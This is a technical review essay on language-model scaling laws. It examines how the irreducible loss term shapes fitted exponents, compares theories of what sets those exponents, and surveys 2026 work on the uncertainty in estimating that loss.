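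All the values of p are below 0.01, so the inference from the observed range of losses was wrong. The thresholds are still tiny by modern standards. Even the smallest models in the Chinchilla study, with about 70 million parameters, exceeded the parameter threshold. The value of p has little effect on the threshold. In the two rows for tokens, p differs by a factor of almost five between the fits, but the threshold hardly changes. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to the published 0.28 has a larger effect, raising the token threshold to about 330 million.

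The result doesn't depend much on the exact value of E either. If E were half as large and the other refitted constants stayed the same, the threshold for parameters would rise to about 68 million. E would have to be close to zero for current models to fall below that threshold. That is possible under the broken power law that Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues prefer, in which a second, slower power law replaces most of the constant. But the slope of the total loss at large scale is then about 0.03, which is also small.

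The qualitative claim therefore holds, and the local exponent at Chinchilla's scale is even smaller than the paper's range of 0.05 to 0.1. It is between 0.014 and 0.022. With the refit constants and unlimited data, the local exponent is in the paper's range for models with about 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The offset formula is more discouraging than the pure power law for anyone who wants the total loss to keep falling at its 2020 rate.

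### A small slope close to the limit

The local exponent can be small because the method learns slowly or because little is left to learn. The slope of the total loss is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a small local exponent doesn't show that the method is inefficient.

An old method of calculating π shows why the difference matters. If a regular polygon is drawn around a circle with a diameter of 1, its perimeter approaches π from above as the number of sides grows. The perimeter is 3.1461 with 48 sides and 3.1427 with 96. On log-log axes, the slope of the perimeter between these two points is about 0.0015, far smaller than any exponent in the literature on language models. But the error, the distance from π, falls to a quarter of its previous value. Despite the small slope of the perimeter, this is a second-order method, as good as the standard grid methods that Succi and colleagues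 use as their benchmark.

The paper's own benchmark follows the same rule. The error of a grid method is its distance from the exact solution, so the limit is already subtracted. The corresponding quantity for a language model is the reducible loss. The running exponent of the total loss is not comparable to the order of a grid method, because the total loss is measured from zero rather than from its limit.

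The table follows the refitted law for parameters, again with unlimited data.

| Parameters | Total loss | Reducible loss | Local exponent | Fall in total loss with ten times as many parameters | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.76 | 3.95 | 0.238 | 38% | 55% |
| 10 million | 3.59 | 1.77 | 0.172 | 27% | 55% |
| 100 million | 2.61 | 0.80 | 0.106 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 0.36 | 0.057 | 9% | 55% |
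| 10 billion | 1.98 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 4% | 55% |
| 100 billion | 1.89 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 2% | 55% |

The local exponent falls by a factor of 18 from the first row to the last, but each tenfold increase in parameters still removes the same share of the reducible loss. Efficiency therefore hasn't changed by the standard that numerical analysts apply to their own methods.

Succi and colleagues could fairly answer that people measure the total loss, whereas the reducible loss depends on an E that nobody knows exactly. But the exponent can be estimated without knowing E. Engineers who don't know the exact solution of an equation often run a simulation on three successively finer grids and compare the changes in the result, because the unknown limit cancels when one result is subtracted from the next. In the table, the loss falls by 0.98 nats from 10 to 100 million parameters and by 0.44 nats from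 100 million to a billion. The ratio of these drops is 2.23, or 10^0.348, which recovers the exponent. Noise makes this harder with real models, because the drops at the bottom of the table are only 0.20 and 0.09 nats, and errors of 0.01 or 0.02 nats in the measured losses would change the estimated exponent considerably.

Efficiency can be judged by comparing the exponents of the reducible loss with a theoretical limit. Hoffmann and colleagues note that training methods of this kind can't be expected to reduce the data term faster than one over the square root of D, the same rate as a Monte Carlo calculation. Their own exponent of 0.28 is well short of 1/2, and they urge future work to raise it. Halving the data term would take 4 times the data at the theoretical limit, about 7 times with the refitted exponent of 0.37, and about 11 times with the original 0.28. That gap is much smaller than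 the one in the 2025 critique, which compared 4 times with 1,024 times.

### What "unsustainable" would require

Returns do diminish in one sense under the offset formula. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes the same share of the reducible loss, but the reducible loss is smaller each time, so the gain in nats is less than half of the previous one. If a model's value were proportional to the nats it saves, each further tenfold increase would take ten times as much compute as the last and add less than half as much value. This is the most favourable reading of the June paper, and its conclusion would be hard to dispute on that assumption.

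The paper doesn't argue for the assumption, though, and there are reasons to doubt it. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found that image models kept improving as classifiers after their loss had nearly flattened. Small differences per token also add up over a long text. The refit leaves a model like Chinchilla with a reducible loss of 0.157 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this comes to 157 nats, so a perfect predictor would typically give the whole passage a probability about 10⁶⁸ times higher than the model would. Some of that gap could be trivial, such as a writer's punctuation habits, and some could be the difference between a sound argument and a flawed one, but the loss measures both in the same way.

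A scaling exponent describes only how loss falls as resources increase. To show that scaling is unsustainable, Succi and colleagues would also have to say what the models are for and how much of the reducible loss must be removed before they are good enough, then estimate the resources needed and compare them with a budget. In the 2025 paper the purpose was reliable science, but the June paper still gives no loss or exponent for scientific tasks. Its abstract refers to energy and its conclusion warns of "energy burnout", but its argument contains no figure for energy or cost.

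The June paper would also have to show that improvements in method can't make up the difference. *Neural Scaling Universality* supports much of its case, arguing that the exponents are fixed for the current type of model, at 1/6 for compute, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. But it also argues that the constants in front of the power laws can improve, and when the exponent is small, even a slight improvement saves a lot of compute. If the reducible loss is c/C^(1/6), the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to the sixth power of c, so lowering c by 10% cuts the compute by 47%. It cites Muon, a newer training algorithm, as an example of a constant-factor gain that leaves the exponent about the same. Such gains may run out, but the June paper doesn't discuss them.

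The paper's remaining support for small exponents is theoretical. It adopts a formula by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It puts d at about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of about 0.04. This would be a much stronger argument than the one about the offset, because the formula describes the reducible part of the loss, which is the distance between a model and its target. But it conflicts with the earlier calculation, in which the true exponent was 1/3 and the offset made it look small. If d is 100, the offset isn't needed to explain the small exponents. An exponent of 1/3 corresponds to a d of 12, so if that exponent is right, either the estimate of d or the formula is wrong.

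## 2020 to 2026: theories of what sets the exponent

Adding an offset raises the fitted exponent but doesn't explain its value. If a sound theory predicted a small exponent for the reducible loss, lowering that loss by scaling would take a lot of compute however anyone fitted the curves. Succi and colleagues think the formula 4/d is such a theory. Later theories give other values and differ on whether better data or a better architecture could raise the exponent.

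### The formula 4/d

Sharma and Kaplan introduced the formula in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). They assume that a trained network represents each input as a point on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and that the correct prediction changes smoothly from point to point. The intrinsic dimension, d, can be far smaller than the number of coordinates in the network's internal vectors.

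A larger network can divide the manifold more finely. If N parameters allow about N cells with sides of length s, then

N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d).

Networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU, in effect fit a flat piece in each cell. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The reducible loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small errors is proportional to the square of the error in the predictions. Therefore

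L − E ∝ (s²)² = s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters, which is 8 times when d is 12 and about 34 million times when d is 100.

Succi and colleagues cite the formula to support the exponents from 0.05 to 0.1, but those exponents describe the total loss. Even if the formula were exact, it would not justify leaving the offset out of the early fits.

The formula fitted artificial data well. Sharma and Kaplan generated the data with fixed "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring internal vectors in the students, and 4/α was close to d. Simple image classifiers also fitted the formula well, but language models did not.

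### A lower bound on the exponent

Sharma and Kaplan give 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so an exponent of 1/3 is possible even with d at 100, the June paper's estimate for language models. Succi and colleagues call the formula a lower bound when they introduce it, but they treat it as an upper bound when they conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 and is therefore "doomed to unsustainability".

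The difference matters because the derivation assumes a function with no special structure. Sharma and Kaplan also trained student networks on the sum of three functions, each with its own three inputs. The measured dimension was about nine, but the exponent matched a dimension of about three, because a network can learn each function separately. Language may well divide into parts too, though nobody has shown that this accounts for its exponent.

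Treating the bound as an equality also conflicts with the 2020 measurements. Kaplan and colleagues measured a slope of 0.076 for total loss against parameters. That slope can't exceed the exponent for the reducible loss, so the exponent must be at least 0.076, but the equality would give only 0.04 if d were 100.

Sharma and Kaplan had seen a similar mismatch. They took internal vectors from the last token of 10,000 passages in the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and estimated d at more than 90, whereas an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a d of about 53. They wrote that the result satisfied the inequality but an equality would have been more exciting. Correcting for the offset widens the mismatch, since an exponent of 1/3 corresponds to a d of 12.

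### The dimension of text

Other measurements of d come much closer to 12. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) estimated d from the final-layer vectors of several language models and got values between about 13 and 20. The formula 4/d then gives exponents of 0.20 to 0.31, not far below Chinchilla's.

The estimation method probably explains some of the difference. Havrilla and Liao used a maximum-likelihood method. Sharma and Kaplan had also tried it on GPT-2, where it gave lower values than their main method in the later layers, and they thought these were probably underestimates. Sampling also affects the estimate. When Sharma and Kaplan took all 1,024 tokens from one passage instead of one token from each of many passages, d fell from over 90 to about 7. They suggested that a single dimension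 may not describe text well.

Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic objection that text is a sequence of discrete tokens, which has no obvious manifold, so the explanation seems not to apply. Sharma and Kaplan could answer that their manifold lies among the network's internal vectors, which are continuous. But the network creates those vectors during training, so d depends on the model as well as the text, and nobody can determine it from the text before training.

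Havrilla and Liao also prove results for transformers without assuming as much smoothness. If a small step s on the manifold can change the correct prediction by an amount proportional to s^h, with h between 0 and 1, the exponent is 2h/d for parameters and 2h/(2h + d) for data. They set h to 1 and compared the predicted data exponents with those measured for 125-million-parameter models trained on web text, database code and simple children's stories. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. This agreement may be weaker support than it appears, because they measured the exponents by fitting straight lines to the total loss, while the theory concerns the error above the minimum. The measured exponents may therefore be too small.

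Their two formulas also imply that the data exponent should be smaller than the parameter exponent. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla runs gave a parameter exponent of 0.348, which would mean 0.26 for data, but the fitted data exponent was 0.366.

### Rough data and turbulence

Succi and colleagues argue that real data may be rougher than the formula assumes, which would lower the exponent further. Their example is a turbulent fluid, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy. Let v be the difference in velocity across an eddy of size l. The eddy's energy is proportional to v² and it lasts for about l/v, so it passes on energy at a rate proportional to v³/l. In Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, this rate is the same at every size, so v is proportional to l^(1/3), whereas in a smooth flow it would be proportional to l. Turbulence therefore has an h of 1/3, and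 sudden bursts of activity reduce it to about 0.27 in one simple model.

They multiply Sharma and Kaplan's exponent by h to get 4h/d, which is 0.013 for a d of 100 and an h of 1/3. The factor of 4 seems to be a mistake, however, because it comes from fitting flat pieces to a smooth function, which they match more closely than a rough one. For a rough function, the error in each cell is proportional to s^h and the loss to s^(2h), which gives Havrilla and Liao's 2h/d, or 0.007 in this example.

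The correction worsens the outlook for rough data, but there is no evidence that text is rough in this sense. Succi and colleagues say they don't claim a direct connection between language models and turbulence, and they don't estimate h for text. The exponents 0.013 and 0.007 are also far below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076.

### One-third from the softmax function

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT argue that the fixed exponents come from the network and that the data mainly affect the coefficients. In physics, systems that differ in detail but have the same exponents belong to one universality class.

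Liu and colleagues give the exponent for training time in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model first gives every possible next token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For one token to get nearly all the probability, its score must be much higher than the others.

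Let b be the typical size of the scores, and suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase b. Most of the remaining loss then comes from contexts where the top two scores are nearly tied. The share of such contexts shrinks in proportion to 1/b, and so does the reducible loss. Training changes b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/b². With τ for training time,

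db/dτ ∝ 1/b², so b³ ∝ τ and L − E ∝ 1/b ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If each step uses new text and the learning-rate schedules are comparable, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the exponent for data is also about 1/3. The derivation holds while b is large but still well below its ideal value. Liu and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues may have found a data exponent of only 0.095 because the Kaplan fit assumed an irreducible loss of zero.

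In Liu and colleagues' single-layer networks, the loss fell almost exponentially when the correct probabilities were nearly even, and approached a power law with an exponent of 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. The exponent stayed the same when they added layers or put power laws into the data. They estimate that text is peaked enough for the theory to apply, because random scores must have a standard deviation of about 6.9 to produce an entropy of 1.69 nats, the original Chinchilla value of E, and the power-law regime begins at a standard deviation of about 4.6.

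In the Pythia models, the spread of the scores at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, as the theory predicts. It then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to changes in the direction of the weights. They saw similar behaviour in small networks but can't derive the exponent for this later part of training.

### From width and depth to compute

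For parameters, *Neural Scaling Universality* combines two more results. The loss due to limited width, m, falls as 1/m because of interference between concepts, and the loss due to limited depth, ℓ, falls as 1/ℓ. The proposed reason for the depth result is that most layers make similar corrections, so adding layers averages out their errors. If each layer were instead a small step in a smooth calculation, the loss due to limited depth would fall as 1/ℓ³, but measurements fit 1/ℓ better.

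A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With coefficients c₁ and c₂, minimizing c₁/m + c₂/ℓ for a fixed N gives

m/ℓ = c₁/(2c₂).

The best networks keep the same proportions as they grow, so N grows as the cube of the width and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). With an exponent of 1/3 for data as well, the exponent for compute is 1/6.

Liu and Gore tested these values on Pythia, on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, a family of models from a 2025 scaling study. All three were consistent with the theory, but the main fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so they don't rule out other values. The separate results for width and depth are weaker still. Pythia covers a narrow range of sizes, and the Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so one can't separate the two effects using their losses. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla runs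 is better evidence because it let the exponents vary and still gave values close to 1/3.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it. In this theory, the exponent for width isn't fixed, and the extra loss due to limited width depends on how steeply token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. The paper's formulas closely match experiments on two collections of English text. It is unclear whether the result carries over to transformers, which use much more context.

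### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues predict the exponent for data from two measurements of the text, γ and β, which are unrelated to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches a limit as n grows, and its distance from that limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β).

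A model can learn to use a distant token only if the correlation stands out from the noise in its training data. With D training tokens, the noise is proportional to 1/√D. The greatest useful distance, n*, is therefore the one at which

n*^(−β) ∝ D^(−1/2), so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the entropy it could still remove by looking further back:

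L − E ∝ n*^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for D | Measured exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured ranges are 95% intervals from the eight smallest datasets in each case. The agreement is impressive for a theory with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. Models with different architectures gave similar results.

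However, the formula describes the reducible loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss on log-log axes, both to estimate γ from the loss against n and to measure the exponents of the learning curves. If the loss approaches a limit above zero, both slopes are too small by about the same factor, so they would agree even though neither is the true exponent. For example, if half the loss over the fitted range were irreducible, the exponent for WikiText would be about 0.28 instead of 0.141. With all twelve dataset sizes for TinyStories, the measured exponents drop to between 0.149 and 0.175. These lower slopes could come from irreducible loss or, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect, from the models' limited context.

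If, however, the entropy of text tends to zero with unlimited context, as an old conjecture holds, the small exponents would need no correction, because they would already describe the reducible loss. This theory would then support the critics of scaling much better than 4/d does.

Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The experiments can't settle it, because the useful distance in them was only a few tens of tokens. The estimate of γ for WikiText uses only three points, and the correlations in WikiText follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens.

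*Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that both theories could be right at different stages. Early in training, the model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent rises to 1/3. This is plausible, but the missing offset could also explain the difference in exponents without a change of regime.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

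Many theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall with rank. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require them. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 nodes, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link. Neither the number of links per node nor the correlation between steps follows a power law in this network. The reducible loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Fitting an exponential approach to a constant instead gave 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

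They then trained similar models with similar settings on data progressively closer to real text. The last column shows the result of applying the Chinchilla formula to their average exponents.

| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Implied exponent for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
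| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Educational web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

These results support Liu and Gore's view that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. But the exponents change a great deal with the data, which counts against their universal mechanism, since it should keep the exponents fixed. Two-layer networks may not be a fair test, because Liu and Gore expect their exponents only in large, well-trained models. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that the random-walk results depended on careful tuning.

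The random walks allow a comparison with the best simple method, which is to count how often each step occurs. With counting, the errors in the estimated probabilities fall as 1/√D. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of these errors, so it falls as 1/D. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is worse than counting's exponent of 1, even on a task this simple. A loss exponent of 1/3 is also further from the Monte Carlo rate than it appears, because the Monte Carlo exponent of 1/2 describes the error, and the corresponding exponent for the loss is 1.

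### What the theories imply for compute

The next table converts the predictions into compute exponents. The 4/d rows treat the bound as an equality and assume the same exponent for data and parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues don't predict a parameter exponent, so their row assumes 1/3.

| Theory or fit | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Exponent for C | Compute multiplier to halve the reducible loss |
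|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/d with d = 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4/d with d = 13 to 20 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 90 to 1,000 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 340 to 1,100 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Chinchilla refit, for comparison | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 49 |

Only the first row implies that scaling is as hopeless as Succi and colleagues suggest, and the 2020 measurements rule it out. The other rows still make scaling expensive, since even a 64-fold increase in compute is hard to repeat many times.

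Whether anyone can improve the exponent depends on which theory is right. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, an architecture that represents the same text in fewer dimensions would have a larger exponent, so *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) proposes the intrinsic dimension as a target for automated searches for better architectures. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the text determines the exponent, and most deep networks would share it but have different coefficients. A developer could choose text with a larger exponent, but a larger exponent on children's stories does little for someone who needs a model of scientific papers. Cagnetta and colleagues also allow for better architectures, because convolutional networks, an older design, learn some artificial languages from less data than transformers do.

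Liu and Gore expect near-term gains to come from the coefficients, but their theory also suggests how the exponent could be improved. The value of 1/3 for training time assumes that training follows the slope of the loss and that the model outputs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. A better optimizer might improve the exponent, as might a model that first chose a group of tokens and then a token within the group. But if the exponent for training time rose from 1/3 to 1/2 and the one for parameters stayed at 1/3, the exponent for compute would rise only from 1/6 to 1/5, and halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 64.

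## August to October 2026: how poorly the irreducible loss is known

The exponents that these theories try to explain come from fits that also estimate E. Three papers published between August and October 2026 found that fits to ordinary sets of training runs leave E uncertain, which makes the exponent uncertain too.

### Why E and the exponent trade off

Training runs over a limited range of compute show how high the loss is, how steeply it falls and how quickly the fall flattens out. The height and the slope are easy to measure. Write s for the local exponent. Since s = α(1 − E/L), a higher E can give the same slope if α is also higher, so only the flattening can separate the two. Under the offset formula the slope changes with scale at a rate of α² × (E/L) × (1 − E/L), and putting s/(1 − E/L) in place of α gives

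rate of flattening = s² × E/(L − E).

At the logarithmic midpoint of the Chinchilla budgets, the loss is about 2.52 nats. The factor E/(L − E) is then 2.2 if E is 1.72 and 3.2 if E is 1.92. Raising E by 0.2 nats therefore increases the flattening, which is a small effect, by about half.

The next table shows how this uncertainty affects predictions. Its middle row is the compute law from the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla runs. The other two rows set E 0.1 nats lower and higher, with the remaining constants chosen to match the middle law closely from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, the range of the nine fixed budgets. The last two columns are for 9 × 10²³ operations, 300 times the top of that range.

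| E | Exponent for C | Largest difference from the middle law within the range | Predicted loss at 300 times the range | Reducible loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72 | 0.157 | 0.007 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 1.82 | 0.178 | none | 1.97 | 0.15 |
| 1.92 | 0.207 | 0.009 | 2.01 | 0.09 |

Within the range, the three laws agree to about 0.01 nats, the accuracy of the reconstructed losses. Beyond it, their predictions diverge. The law with the lowest E predicts that reaching a loss of 2.01 takes about 8 × 10²² operations, while the law with the highest E predicts 11 times as many.

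A fit to hundreds of runs can detect a difference smaller than the error in any one of them. The refit's standard error for E is just 0.03, but that figure holds only if the formula is exactly right. The two published Chinchilla estimates of E, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by more than the steps in the table.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) demonstrates the trade-off on real models that process images and text. With six points per system over a roughly tenfold range of compute, lowering E reduced every fitted exponent. But the gap between the two designs' exponents barely changed, staying between 0.077 and 0.078 when E for the mixed image and text data varied by 10% in either direction. Researchers who fit two methods with a shared E can therefore be fairly sure which one scales better, even if neither exponent is accurate.

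### Different fits to the same runs

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec of the University of Cambridge and Spencer Frei of Google DeepMind measured how much competing fits can differ. The standard method, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, starts a local search from each point on a grid of initial values and keeps the constants with the lowest fitting error. It doesn't show whether other constants would fit better, or whether very different ones would fit almost as well.

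Mlodozeniec and Frei used four published sets of 81 to 149 runs, from the Chinchilla study, Meta's Llama 3, a study at Apple, and Delphi, an open suite of models from the Marin project. For each set, they fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla formula from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well and picked those with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

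These factors are large because the curves are nearly flat at that scale, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. In the table above, a spread of 0.09 nats, or less than 5% of the loss, corresponds to an elevenfold difference in compute. Developers pay for compute, so the elevenfold difference is the relevant one for a budget.

The factors also reflect poor optimization. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so some of the rival fits qualified only because the standard fit was poor. Starting from a finer grid usually narrowed the range. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also found the extremes by local search, so they may have missed wider ones. The range of 14 to 146 is best understood as the uncertainty for someone who uses the usual procedure. Better fitting could reduce it by an unknown amount.

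To establish the lowest possible error, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search that rules out whole regions of constants. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. For a box of possible constants, the lowest and highest corners then give the lowest and highest predictions for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these unavoidable errors gives a minimum error for the box. The search discards any box whose minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, cuts the others in half, and repeats. This works well for finding the best fit, but mapping all the near-best fits with five constants took more computing power than they had, so they have no proven range for the four real datasets.

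They do have one for an artificial dataset with three constants. The dataset has ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, generated with 2% random noise from a curve designed to be ambiguous. Two fits whose errors differ by less than 0.12% give estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differ by a factor of 74.6, again at 300 times the range. This proves that better optimization can't always remove the ambiguity, but the factor is weak evidence about real runs, which are more numerous and usually less noisy.

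The artificial example also shows that a full survey of near-best fits can miss the truth entirely if the formula is wrong, because the survey covers only the uncertainty within that formula. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. The curve behind the data has no irreducible loss and is a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. At 3 × 10²³ operations the curve gives a loss of about 0.045, but every offset fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. These predictions are too high because the offset formula can match the bend only with a positive E. Ferbach and colleagues proposed this kind of change in slope for real language models.

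Experience with one of the four real datasets is more encouraging. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the published description of one of the Delphi models, reports that the project registered a forecast for its largest run before training it. That run used 10²³ operations, 300 times the compute behind the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. The outer laws in the table above differ from the middle one by more than 2% when extrapolated equally far. Careful extrapolation can do much better than the range of possible fits suggests. But a single success doesn't show how often it will, and forecasting the loss at one larger scale is easier than finding the limit of the curve.

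### Different samples of small models

Repeating an experiment is another way to test an estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their values of E, the irreducible loss, varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of E are unreliable until the loss begins to level off, which it had not done at these sizes.

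This affected a practical comparison in the same paper. A transformer can normalize its internal values before each main operation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the fits at 134 million. When each design had its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but when they shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both kinds of fit predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the check could not show which was right. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it performed better at scales near the data and was easier to tune.

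Repeated samples reveal random error, but small models can also bias the fit, because their loss depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues chose settings at random, 7.9% of the models with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. With 4 or 16 choices of settings at each size, the points showed no usable scaling law, and an accurate one appeared only with 256. Too little tuning therefore inflates the fitted exponent, as Porian and colleagues had found. It also raises E by making the curve appear to flatten more.

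### Fitting the differences between losses

Subtracting one loss from another cancels E, just as engineers cancel the unknown limit when they compare successively finer grids. For two runs of the same model, one with D tokens and one with √2 times as many, the Chinchilla formula gives

L(D) − L(√2 D) = B(1 − 2^(−β/2))/D^β.

The right-hand side is a pure power law with exponent β, so a straight line fitted to these differences on log-log axes gives β without an estimate of E. This avoids the problem Barkeshli and colleagues raised about subtracting an uncertain E first.

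In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this method to derive a scaling law called Farseer from about 1,000 models. Subtracting the losses of runs with the same model size also removes the loss caused by limited model size. The differences fell along nearly straight lines, with an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence for a power law in data, and the evidence doesn't depend on E. They then fitted a separate line for each model size and found smooth formulas for how its slope and height change with size. Finally, they subtracted the data term from the measured losses, which left E plus the loss due to model size.

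In the fitted formula, the exponent for data falls from 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. Barkeshli and colleagues reported a similar variation, but this result, unlike theirs, doesn't depend on estimating a separate constant for each model size.

Farseer's average error was 0.50% on a group of larger runs that included a model with 25 billion parameters, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Cancelling E can't explain all of this improvement, because Farseer also has nine constants instead of five. The method didn't measure E either. The formula for its last step combines E with the loss due to model size, and with the published constants this sum falls from 0.45 bits per character at a billion parameters to 0.10 at a trillion, and then towards zero. That limit is implausible as an estimate of the entropy of text, even though Farseer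 predicted the 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tried a more general version at Meta. They took every pair of runs in which one had at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. They fitted the differences in loss within these "dominated pairs", then estimated E as the median of what remained after subtracting the fitted reducible loss from each run's loss. This is a cleaner test than Farseer because it keeps the Chinchilla formula and changes only how it is fitted. The table gives the average prediction errors on the Farseer runs and on SK-Grid, a new set of 134 runs.

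| Runs to predict | Farseer, standard fit | Farseer, differences | SK-Grid, standard fit | SK-Grid, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48% | 1.40% | 0.83% | 0.59% |
| More data | 1.98% | 2.61% | 1.44% | 1.38% |
| Far beyond the fitted range in both | 2.46% | 0.79% | 5.17% | 3.67% |

The largest gains are in the last row, where an error in E should matter most. Videau and colleagues infer that much of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation error comes from a poorly determined E. This is plausible, but the last row is based on only seven runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid, and one of the other errors rose. Videau and colleagues also point out that using pairs gives more weight to runs at the edges of the range, which could explain part of the gain.

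Differences are also more sensitive to noise. Under the 2024 refit, √2 times as much data would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only 0.009 nats, so an error of 0.01 nats in either loss would be larger than the difference itself. Using all the pairs helps because runs that are further apart have larger differences. But keeping only the pairs in which the larger run did better discards some of the noise in one direction, so the smallest differences will look too large on average.

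### A different formula gives a different E

The main proposal in *Skaling* is a new formula,

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, in which extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. When k is below 1, extra data helps larger models more, and the measured losses show this pattern. The best split of a compute budget follows the same rule as before, so the reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of k × αβ/(α + β). The next table applies this to the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to the same two datasets. Losses are in bits per character for Farseer and nats per token for SK-Grid.

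| Runs | Formula | E | Exponent for C | Error far beyond the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.45 | 0.13 | 2.46% |
| Farseer | with k | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 1.75 | 0.16 | 5.17% |
| SK-Grid | with k | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.70% |

Adding one constant to the formula removes most of E in the first dataset and a third of it in the second, and the exponent for compute falls by a third or more in both. The variation between repeated fits doesn't reflect this dependence on the formula. For SK-Grid, that variation was 0.02 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.06 with the new one, but the two estimates of E differ by 0.61. E also depends on which runs are fitted. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to only the lower-compute runs at the edges of SK-Grid, E rose from 1.75 to 2.16.

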